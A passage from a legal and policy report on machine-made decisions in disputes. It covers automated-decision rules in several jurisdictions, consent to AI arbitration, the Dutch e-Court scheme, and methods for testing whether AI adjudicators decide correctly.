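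The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The carpet formula may therefore fall outside the AI Act while Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints from users whose posts they removed or whose accounts they suspended because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone. Software may still make the initial decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The smallest platforms are generally exempt.

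This rule doesn't cover every decision a marketplace makes. A seller can complain if software removes a listing as counterfeit, and get a decision that involves staff. But if software refunds a buyer for a late parcel, the decision may not involve any content that Article 20 covers. In that case, the seller has to rely on Article 22, consumer and contract law, or the marketplace's own appeal process.

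Couriers and drivers have stronger protection. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person who works through a digital labour platform. Unlike Article 20(6), this rule applies to the first decision, so a level 4 system doesn't comply even if it offers a quick appeal.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A courier relies on that national law when challenging a platform. If a country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

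### The United Kingdom since the 2025 Act

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. A footnote in Vos's Sydney lecture still mentions Article 22 as a source of uncertainty in the UK.

The main change is that the UK now generally allows solely automated decisions with a significant effect, provided the organisation has safeguards. In the EU, such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK safeguards require the organisation to tell the individual about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

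The old approach still applies to health data and the other sensitive categories. A solely automated decision that relies even partly on such data needs either explicit consent or both a basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest. The agency reviewing the woman with multiple sclerosis would have to satisfy this rule as well as the Social Security Act. So the 1998 Act settles the second of the five questions but not the later ones.

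For the imagined deposit scheme, UK data law is now fairly permissive. Most carpet disputes involve no sensitive data, and a level 4 process with a real appeal could provide the required safeguards. The scheme would also have to comply with Schedule 10 to the Housing Act 2004, under which an authorised scheme must offer a way to resolve disputes without litigation but can't make the parties use it. It would therefore have to leave the courts open to any landlord or tenant who didn't want a machine to decide the dispute.

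### The United States: a balancing test and scattered statutes

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. This rule doesn't bind private marketplaces or give people a general right to a human decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told courts to weigh the individual's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

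That case was about disability benefits. The Court allowed the government to stop payments before an oral hearing, partly because such decisions rested largely on medical documents. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments to people in acute need. An American agency might therefore be able to do what the screening advised against without violating due process, if the claimant could get a full hearing afterwards. Using a machine could change the calculation in both directions, by raising the risk of error and by saving money that the agency could spend on hearings.

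Courts have closely examined the use of secret scoring software. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check the scores that could cost them their jobs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing but not to treat it as decisive. Both cases concerned scores that people used to make decisions, so they offer little guidance on software that makes the final decision itself.

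State legislatures are adding rules for particular settings. In September 2026, California passed a law on firing workers by AI alone, but it covers only employment and doesn't help a tenant or an online seller. The state's privacy regulations are broader. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology in place of people for significant decisions, including some about housing, lending and jobs, must give notice and usually offer an opt-out, though in many cases they can offer an appeal to a person instead of the opt-out.

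A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would apply even to AI drafts that a judge signs. It would treat a judge's knowing or reckless use of AI in court opinions as professional misconduct, according to Cedar News' *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). The bill was not yet law when the article appeared in late November 2026. If it passed in that form, New York would be stricter about level 3 than most European countries.

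### Australia: when a computer's output counts as a decision

Several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as that official's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does much the same for the immigration minister.

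These provisions give the affected person somebody to appeal against, but they don't make the decision correct or give the program powers that the official lacked. If the program applies the wrong rule, the decision is still unlawful and still counts as the official's.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when no such provision applies. A tax officer entered information into a template, and the system generated a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000. The letter indicated that this included interest. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to waive it.

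Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it outwardly. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but no one had reached one. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He warned that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation, or an authority could disown its own letters by pointing to what its staff had been thinking.

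The majority's approach puts the risk on the person who relied on the letter. An agency that wants to automate decisions should therefore have a statute that makes the output binding on the agency too. Without one, a result in a claimant's favor may not legally count as a decision.

### The position in December 2026

The table applies these rules to particular decisions. "Unregulated" means that no special rule on automated decisions covers the decision, but ordinary contract, consumer and discrimination law still applies.

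| Decision | Position | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| A European court imposes a final machine-made judgment on a party who objects | Treat as forbidden | Article 6 is disputed, and national law would have to change first |
| A platform in the EU closes a courier's account by software alone | Forbidden, through national law | The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision |
| A platform in the EU rejects a complaint about a removed post by software alone | Forbidden, except for the smallest platforms | Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act |
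| A French online arbitration service relies solely on an algorithm that processes personal data | Forbidden | French statute |
| A German court processes an undisputed payment claim by machine | Allowed with safeguards | The debtor can object |
| A deposit scheme in the EU decides at level 4 between individuals | Allowed with safeguards | An Article 22 exception must apply; AI Act duties may follow in December 2027 |
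| A UK deposit scheme decides at level 4 without sensitive data | Allowed with safeguards | Notice, representations, human intervention and a way to contest; the courts stay open |
| A UK agency ends a disability benefit by machine | Allowed with safeguards, under stricter conditions | Health data needs explicit consent, or a legal basis and a substantial public interest |
| An Australian agency decides by computer under a deeming statute | Allowed with safeguards | The decision counts as the official's, with the usual rights of review |
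| A US marketplace refunds a small purchase by software | Mostly unregulated | State laws vary |
| Two companies in the EU let software value a shareholding, with no decision about an individual | Unregulated by Article 22 | The AI Act may apply from December 2027 if the process is dispute resolution with legal effects |

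## Obtaining valid consent and an enforceable award

An arbitrator's power, unlike a court's, comes from the parties' agreement, which can also settle how the arbitrator will work. Vos (2026) argues in *AI in Arbitration* that people may therefore choose a machine that a court could not impose on them. Businesses already choose the law, place and procedure for their disputes, and he is not unduly worried about letting them choose a machine too. He thinks the bigger question is what happens when the process goes wrong.

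However, the Dutch legal scholars Netjes and Lodder (2019), in *e-Court*, read European human rights law as allowing people to waive access to a court, but not a fair hearing or an independent and impartial tribunal. If they are right, and Vos is right that an AI probably can't be such a tribunal, nobody could validly agree to have an AI decide their dispute. Vos doesn't draw that conclusion for arbitration. The case law may also be less strict. In *Suovaniemi v. Finland* (1999), which Netjes and Lodder cite, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the parties had waived an objection to an arbitrator's impartiality.

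### What the parties have to know

A subcontractor who agrees to arbitration probably expects a person to read his emails. Agreeing to let software or AI decide the dispute is a separate choice, and he needs five facts to make it.

1. Does a machine decide, and will a person read the evidence before the decision takes effect? The label "AI-assisted" is too vague to answer this.

2. What did the developers train it on? The provider should list the past cases by type, date and winning side. Most parties couldn't assess such a list themselves, but a trade association or a tenants' group could do it for them.

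3. Who pays for it? If one side's industry provides most of the income, the other side should know before agreeing.

4. What review exists, and can a person look at the merits again?

5. What does refusing cost? The provider should state the fee and the usual wait for a human decision.

### Agreeing before or after the dispute

Consent is much better informed when it is given after a dispute arises. Once the carpet dispute has started, the tenant knows that her case depends on a text message about a radiator, so she can ask whether the software will read it. When she signed the tenancy agreement, she had no reason to think about the radiator or how a dispute would be decided.

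Consent is also harder to get once a dispute has begun, because a party who gains from delay can refuse any quick procedure. This partly explains the AI Arbitrator's slow start, since both sides have to opt in.

A clause in standard terms avoids this problem by fixing the choice early, usually to suit whoever wrote the contract. Such clauses are suspect under European consumer law. In the UK, section 91 of the Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitration clause automatically unfair to a consumer for claims of up to £5,000. A landlord who lets flats as a business therefore couldn't enforce a clause that sent a £400 dispute with his tenant to a machine arbitrator.

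A company can keep most of the benefit by binding only itself. It would promise in its terms to accept the machine's decision if the customer asks for one after a dispute arises. The company then can't stall, and the customer already knows what her case is about when she decides whether to use the machine.

### Horton's prediction for the United States

American law enforces standard-form clauses far more readily. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites research that found that 81% of the hundred largest US firms had arbitration clauses in their consumer contracts. He argues, for three reasons, that machines will start deciding American disputes through these clauses well before they do so in court.

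The US Constitution provides for judges who take oaths and draw salaries, but has no such rules for arbitrators. Arbitrators also generally don't have to give reasons, so software could fill the role even if it couldn't explain its decisions.

The second is technical. Horton thinks software can already handle some of the simple disputes that companies often send to arbitration, such as debt collection and claims that a firm wrongly treated its employees as contractors. For the contractor claims, he cites Blue J, a Canadian program that predicts how tax courts classify workers and gets more than 90% right. He says this figure comes from the program's training data, which would make it a poor guide to accuracy on new cases.

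The third is arbitration fees. Since about 2019, lawyers have filed thousands of individual arbitrations against one company at once. Under the AAA fee schedule that Horton cites, the company paid $300 for each of the first 500 cases, $225 for each of the next 1,000, $150 for each of the next 1,500 and $75 for each one after that. For 5,000 cases, the fees total $750,000. Software could decide all of these cases without a separate arbitrator for each.

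Horton argues that federal law doesn't require courts to enforce a clause that calls for a machine to arbitrate. The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 makes agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration" enforceable, and dictionaries of the time defined arbitration as a decision by a "person". The Act also refers to arbitrators as "he or they" and lets courts overturn awards for corruption, which a machine can't commit. If Horton is right, each state can allow or forbid machine arbitration; otherwise, the FAA would probably override any state ban.

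The legal part of this argument weakens the prediction. A company that wants a reliable award won't risk a clause that the FAA may not cover when it can pay a person to sign the award. Horton would let arbitrators use AI as long as they don't treat its output as conclusive, so the more likely result is that arbitrators will quickly sign many awards drafted by AI.

Horton's reading of "person" is also open to challenge. He accepts that the word can include companies, so an accounting firm could be an arbitrator. If the firm had its software decide the case, the arbitrator would still be a "person" even though no human had judged the dispute. To answer this, Horton would have to rely on his demand for meaningful human input, which he takes from case law on sentencing rather than from the 1925 dictionaries.

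Arbitration providers have been more cautious than their incentives suggest. The AAA's AI product requires both sides' agreement and a human signature. Horton recounts that the National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 debt collection cases in 2006 and agreed to stop in 2009 after regulators found it had extensive ties to the collection industry. The AAA now refuses such cases unless the consumer consents. But Horton wrote mostly about older prediction tools, and he noted that language models, which can write reasons, make robot arbitrators more likely.

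### The Dutch e-Court

The Netherlands has tried something close to what Horton describes. e-Court, a private foundation, began offering online dispute resolution in 2009 with government support. At first it relied on notaries' documents to make its outcomes enforceable. The justice ministry decided this was invalid, and e-Court turned to arbitration. From 2014 it took only debt collection cases. It handled 20,000 in 2017 and expected twice as many in 2018. By then, 94% of Dutch health insurers had put e-Court in their standard terms.

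To collect an unpaid bill, an insurer had a bailiff's firm send the customer a letter. She had one month to choose the ordinary courts over an online procedure. If she did nothing, the procedure opened on a Monday morning, and she had until Friday at five to respond. If she responded, a human arbitrator decided the case after a second week of exchanges. Otherwise, e-Court awarded the claim unless it seemed clearly unlawful or unfounded.

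Netjes and Lodder report that only 12% of defendants responded. If that share held in 2017, about 17,600 people got a default award that year. In each of these cases, after a person had checked the insurer's standard terms, software identified the parties, picked a template, determined the result and looked for odd claims, such as very old or very large debts. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so e-Court issued the software's decision in the name of an arbitrator who made only random checks. Members of parliament quoted one arbitrator as saying that he signed without looking.

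Consent was the weakest part of the scheme. In some early cases the creditor's terms had no arbitration clause, and e-Court relied on the customer's failure to answer its notice. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports that a court refused to enforce two awards made this way, one for T-Mobile and one for a water company, because without a valid agreement they were contrary to public policy. In 2012, however, a court accepted a clause that a company had added to its terms after the customer signed, because the company had told the customer, who had not objected.

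Silence could therefore count against the same person three times, when she does not answer a notice of new terms, then the letter about her right to go to court, and then the claim itself. Each time, she may simply have stopped opening her post, which is common among people in debt.

In January 2018 a debt counsellors' report and a series of press investigations attacked the scheme. They said customers didn't understand they could refuse, that e-Court was secretive and that it depended on the insurers for its income. Its fee was €85, but getting a court's permission to enforce each award cost €124. e-Court kept how it covered the difference confidential. Netjes and Lodder, who defend the scheme, see no explanation except that the companies paid.

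The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2018), in *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk*, shared some of these doubts. The minister questioned whether the average consumer could foresee the consequences of the choice, and whether a month to choose a court protected people enough. He called fully automated decisions a concern. He also found no legal basis for charging debtors for the bailiff's letter that told them they could refuse e-Court, a charge MPs put at €133.

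Netjes and Lodder answer that most of the criticism was political. Ordinary Dutch courts also grant undisputed debt claims with little scrutiny, and they make a profit on them that one lawyer estimated at €200 million a year. That is a fair reply to complaints about quality but not to complaints about consent, because e-Court, unlike a state court, needed the debtor's agreement. Netjes and Lodder partly concede this. They call silence too weak a basis for giving up the right to go to court, and they recommend explicit consent if e-Court ever resumes.

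There is little independent evidence of how accurate the awards were. The claim that nobody ever proved an e-Court calculation wrong comes from *Digitally Produced Judgements in Modern Court Proceedings*, by Jongbloed, Nakad-Weststrate and colleagues, and Nakad-Weststrate founded e-Court. People who never replied were unlikely to find mistakes, and a correct calculation doesn't prove that the customer owed the debt.

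The courts ended the scheme by withholding permission to enforce its awards. In the Netherlands, a court must briefly review an award before it can be enforced. In early 2018 the courts stopped approving e-Court's awards while they waited for the Supreme Court to rule on several questions, which were likely to include whether an automated default award was valid. e-Court suspended its work. In November 2018 the law professor Bauw (2018), in *Geschillen als handelswaar*, was still calling for a Supreme Court decision, and e-Court was still closed when Netjes and Lodder published their article the next year. If a provider needs the courts to enforce its awards, they can put it out of business without ruling against it on the merits.

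### Whether an arbitrator has to be human

Other countries have rules like the Dutch one. Horton cites a Scottish rule that only an individual may be an arbitrator, a French decree that requires a natural person, and a 2015 English judgment to the same effect. The French rule covers domestic arbitration, and the code doesn't list it among the provisions that also apply to international cases. The English judgment is hard to reconcile with Vos's claim that parties may agree to have a machine finally determine their dispute.

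If the machine's decision isn't an award, the parties may still have made a contract to accept it, as they do when they ask an expert to value a building. To enforce the decision, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract rather than use the faster procedure the law provides for awards. That may be good enough for two companies with a valuation dispute. The agreement should state whether the parties want an award or a decision that binds them only by contract.

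### Whether a human arbitrator may delegate to software

Naming a person as arbitrator doesn't protect the award if she lets software do her job. Courts barred arbitrators from delegating their work long before computers existed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes an 1853 Virginia decision in its coverage of an American case about AI. The Virginia court set aside an award after the arbitrators had appointed other people to examine the accounts and vouchers, then adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers.

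An arbitrator who signs a machine's draft without opening the exhibits is doing much the same, but one who reads them first is in a stronger position. In the Yukos arbitrations, worth about $50 billion, Russia objected that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the awards. The Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected that objection in 2020. Someone else can write the text as long as the arbitrators make the decision themselves.

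Professional guidelines take the same line:

- The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines (2024) forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI. Software may not replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence.
- The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline (2025) tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers, and holds them responsible for the whole award. It also warns them against handing over legal analysis or the interpretation of facts where this could influence the decision.
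- The AAA's guidance for its own arbitrators (2025) likewise expects them to keep their independent judgment.

JAMS, a competitor of the AAA, has issued guidelines only on handling cases that involve AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

These guidelines normally bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them. The AI Arbitrator analyses the case before the human does, which would be hard to reconcile with the Chartered Institute's warning. But the parties have agreed to that order of work, and an arbitrator who follows the agreed procedure isn't exceeding her powers. An arbitrator who uses a chatbot without telling anyone has no such agreement to rely on.

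### Overturning an award in the United States

Section 10 of the FAA lets a court vacate (set aside) an award on a few grounds: fraud or corruption, an arbitrator's evident bias, serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, and exceeding the arbitrator's powers. Error is not one of these grounds, so if the software misreads the site manager's "go ahead" and the arbitrator misses the mistake, the subcontractor will probably still be bound by the award. The Supreme Court has held that the parties can't expand these grounds by contract, so any review of the merits must happen inside the arbitration.

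When an arbitrator secretly delegates a decision to AI, the best-fitting ground for challenging the award is that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. This was one of the arguments in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case to raise the issue.

John LaPaglia, a customer of the games marketplace Steam, lost an AAA arbitration against its owner, Valve. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the December holidays. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case and had combined claims without consent. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports that, according to the petition, the arbitrator had said that he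 used AI to write articles and that he wanted to decide quickly because he had planned a trip to the Galapagos Islands.

These details raise suspicion but prove little. People who use AI for articles may still write their own awards, and a diligent arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks. A losing party will rarely have better evidence unless the arbitrator has to record and disclose what software he used.

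In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without reaching the question, Bloomberg Government reports, because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute was below $75,000. LaPaglia's original claim was about antitrust, but a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *Badgerow*, prevented the judge from basing jurisdiction on that claim, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). Consumers with small claims will often have to go to a state court instead, and the FAA gives them only three months to challenge an award.

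While the case was pending, Reynolds wrote that no American court had ruled on whether AI authorship alone is enough to vacate an award. The dismissal left that question open. The Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI, but it doesn't bind American courts. A ruling on the AI Arbitrator would be more useful to anyone drafting a clause, because the parties who use it have agreed to the AI's role.

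### Enforcing an award abroad

If the losing company keeps its money in another country, the winner will usually rely on the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined. The winner presents the award and the arbitration agreement to a court there, which must enforce the award unless a ground for refusal in Article V applies. No court has yet settled how these grounds apply to an award made entirely by a machine, so the table shows the arguments a loser could try.

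| Ground in Article V | What the loser could argue | What would help the winner |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement is invalid | The law that governs the clause forbids machine arbitrators, or the loser never accepted the clause | A suitable governing law and a separate signature |
| The loser had no proper notice or couldn't present its case | The notice went to a dead address, or the software ignored an exhibit | Proof of delivery and a log of what the software processed |
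| The award goes beyond what the parties submitted | The software decided a claim that nobody made | A closed list of claims |
| The tribunal or procedure wasn't what the parties agreed | They chose a person and got a machine | A clause that names the machine and describes its role |
| A court where the arbitration took place set the award aside | That country requires a natural person | A different legal seat, or a human arbitrator who really decides |
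| Local law doesn't allow arbitration of this kind of dispute | The case concerns, for example, a consumer or an employee | Checking the law where the loser has assets |
| Enforcement would violate public policy | Nobody heard the loser, or no human judged the case | Informed consent and a real human review |

Vos expects that a party could challenge an award on public policy, among other grounds. He also cites section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996, which allows a challenge in England if someone procured the award in a way contrary to public policy. Courts usually read this ground narrowly, and a country's rule about who may arbitrate at home isn't necessarily part of its public policy. Still, the winner can't know in advance how a court will rule, and a company that may have to enforce an award in five countries has to expect the strictest of the five to matter.

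A scheme that already holds the disputed money can pay the winner directly, which avoids most of the difficulty of enforcing an award. Valid consent is then even more important, because no court checks the decision before it takes effect.

### What to put in the clause

A consent clause for machine-made or machine-drafted decisions should cover these points:

- Who finds the facts, who applies the rule and who can change the result. If a person signs, the clause should require that person to read the evidence.
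- The system's name and version, and what happens if the provider changes it before the decision.
- Where the parties can find a description of the training data and the test results.
- Who pays the provider, including any payments from one party's industry.
- What a human will review on request, on what grounds, by when and at what cost.
- How to refuse, what the alternative costs and how long it takes. Refusing must not count against a party.
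- That silence isn't consent. Each party should accept the machine's role with a separate signature or click, and a consumer should do so after the dispute has arisen.
- Whether the result is an arbitral award or a contractual decision, which law governs the agreement, and which country is the legal seat.
- What records the provider keeps and how a party can get them for a court challenge.
- What happens if a court refuses to recognise the decision. The dispute should then go to a human adjudicator, and the time limit for suing should stop running in the meantime, as far as the law allows.

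## Testing whether the machine decides correctly

A machine's decision can be wrong even if a well-drafted clause makes it binding. Only a test can show how often the machine is right, but disputes don't come with known correct answers to test against. A developer testing software for reading handwritten postcodes can check each result against the envelope. In a dispute over a rental deposit, nobody can look up who stained the carpet, and two careful adjudicators may disagree about what counts as fair wear and tear.

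The tester has to compare the machine's decisions with some standard, usually past outcomes, the decisions of a blind panel of human adjudicators, or experts' marks for the machine's reasoning. A machine that decides badly can still score well on any of these.

### What each yardstick hides

Past outcomes are easy to test against, since a scheme already has thousands of them, but a match shows only that the software did what an earlier adjudicator did. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian dispute over a stolen truck. The owner insured it on 19 December 2002 and reported it stolen on 23 December. The insurer claimed that the theft happened on 18 December, a day before the policy began. The district commission told the owner to go to a civil court, the state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and the national commission agreed with the state commission. Software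 that told the insurer to pay would have failed a test against the district decision and passed one against either of the later decisions.

Past judgments can also give away the answer. A judge writes the facts of a case after deciding whom to believe, so a tester who copies them into the test file has settled the dispute in advance. If the file records that the tenant spilled red wine, the software only has to calculate the amount owed. A fair test uses the photographs and messages that the parties submitted.

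Matching a real judgment is hard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, had models decide 100 Chinese civil cases and scored the results against the real judgments. In the main version, having the models act out a trial first raised the total score only from 5.11 to 5.19. In all six versions, the models did worst on the amounts of money, which is a bad sign for using them to divide a disputed sum such as £400. Kimi-K2.5, which played the judge in the main version, also assigned the scores.

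Researchers can sometimes build a test whose correct answers they know. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* describes an experiment that hid one term of a contract and offered readers four possible versions of it. Language models picked what the parties had written nearly nine times in ten, and lay readers about half the time. This tests knowledge of what contracts usually contain, but disputes are often about something unusual. A deposit scheme could instead stage some damage, for example by pouring wine on one old carpet and radiator water on another, so that its staff know what happened to each.

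A blind panel decides the same case files as the machine without seeing its answers. For a deposit scheme, the panel's decisions are the best standard to test the machine against, because the panel starts from the parties' own evidence. But the panel can still be wrong, and if all its members think carpets last fifteen years when they last ten, software that makes the same mistake will be marked correct. And if the scheme records only one agreed answer per case, nobody can see how much the panel disagreed first.

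Experts who mark the reasoning can catch a correct result that rests on an invented rule. But their marks may be only weakly related to whether the result is correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three people marked 60 answers for how comprehensive the reasoning was. Answers that predicted the outcome correctly scored almost the same on average as those that predicted it wrongly (correlation 0.08). The markers also barely agreed with one another, with agreement of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

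*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that experiments with language models have shown that legal prose can be persuasive without the hard work of legal reasoning behind it. This is a problem for Volokh's test for questions of law, because the test treats a persuasive opinion as a sound one.

### Using one language model to mark another

Expert marking is expensive, so many researchers have a language model do it. The evidence that a model's marks match an expert's is mixed. Eric Posner found a very high correlation between the exam grades he gave and those ChatGPT gave, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a model's marks on 50 appeal cases. Their agreement with the model on the category of result was 0.45 after allowing for chance,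 which the paper calls substantial but which is moderate on a widely used scale.

The human rights study is a stronger warning. Its three machine markers agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09), yet their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). Machine markers may therefore agree because they share the same tendencies. A scheme could use a model to pick out decisions for its experts to read, but shouldn't rely on one to decide whether another model has passed.

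### Language models against federal judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions presented the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision as consistent or inconsistent with precedent. If only the law matters, the result should depend on precedent and not on how the defendant is presented.

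Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students behaved the same way in the earlier experiment, while the federal judges did the opposite. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight saw each version and the comparison with them rests on little data.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. They report this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited.

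Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on an experiment with a clearer legal answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022) first ran the experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a fictitious car accident case. They varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case.

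GPT-5 reportedly scored 100%, and the judges scored 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner, describing the experiment in an April 2026 lecture, said the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

The judges' score is the more surprising of the two, because choosing at random between the two possible laws would have scored about 50%. Their score fits Klerman and Spamann's conclusion that there was at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, add that judges who should have used South Dakota's standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

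*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but concedes that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using discretion the standard allows. That could excuse some of the South Dakota decisions but not the errors under Wyoming's rule. The comparison may also favor the machine. GPT-5 may have seen Klerman and Spamann's experiment in training, because they published it before OpenAI released the model. Federal judges also normally have clerks to research a technical point like this one.

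A deposit scheme can't use the 52% as its human baseline, because a federal judge may rarely have to choose between two states' accident laws, while a deposit adjudicator sees stained carpets every week. Both experiments also supplied the facts, so they tested only whether a model applies the law to them, which is the easy part of the dispute over wine and water.

### Whether following the rule every time is a fault

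Posner regards the model's rigidity as a possible weakness. Law students apply the law rigidly too, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a more formal version from *Judge AI*: GPT decided nearly as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT is worse than the professionals.

This doesn't follow, because professionals can be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. It also isn't clear that experienced judges generally let sympathy influence how they apply the law, since Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect among their 61 judges.

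*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence of a fault in how AI models decide. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

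If the tenant who was in hospital appeals two days late, a model with this fault would bar the appeal under one instruction and ignore the deadline under the other. A human adjudicator would probably ask how late she was, why, and whether the delay harmed the landlord.

Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. This is a little more encouraging than what Posner and Saran found when they tried and failed to change GPT-4o, but rewriting a scheme's instructions is unlikely to fix the problem.

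Whether a machine is right to be rigid depends on the law it applies. If a deadline is strict, the machine is right to enforce it, and an adjudicator who hears a late appeal makes an error, even if out of kindness. If the rules allow late appeals for good cause, a machine that never finds good cause is getting the law wrong.

A scheme can test whether the machine decides correctly by giving it matched files. For example, it can submit the same late appeal with and without a letter from a hospital, first under rules that allow exceptions and then under rules that don't. The letter should change the result only under the rules that allow exceptions.

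Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. They generally regard consistency as a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. In the imagined scheme, one adjudicator's wrong idea about carpets may come to light when colleagues decide similar cases differently, but a machine's decisions never conflict in a way that would alert anyone to a mistake.

### Writing a whole decision

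Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and people who want to join it must sit an exam. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on this exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. In some tests, the models could search a library of Polish legal texts.

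The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their judgments contained invented material, citations to the wrong provisions and weak arguments. Karp and colleagues had prepared with five past exams, on which the results looked fairly good. Anyone who had stopped testing there would have got the wrong impression. The researchers also had models mark the written judgments, and these marks often differed from the official committee's.

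OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several models that write better. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on magistrate-level tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 6.46, against 5.20 for GPT-4.1, one of the models that failed in Poland. No model reached 70% of the maximum score. Four language models marked the answers and produced almost identical rankings, but at least three of the four were among the models tested.

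*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the best model had scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks. It also describes a blind comparison in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. The Polish result therefore probably understates how well today's best models do legal writing.

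The 89% figure still doesn't show what share of disputes a model would decide correctly. LegalBench consists of separate legal tasks, and the professors compared answers to hypothetical cases, where nobody disputes the facts, but a deposit adjudicator spends much of the day deciding which of two people to believe.

### Giving the machine the same case twice

If the machine awards £200 for a file on Monday and nothing for the same file on Tuesday, at least one of the decisions is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the correct answer. Stability is therefore the easiest thing to test. A stable machine can still be wrong, since software that always overlooks radiators will make the same mistake every time.

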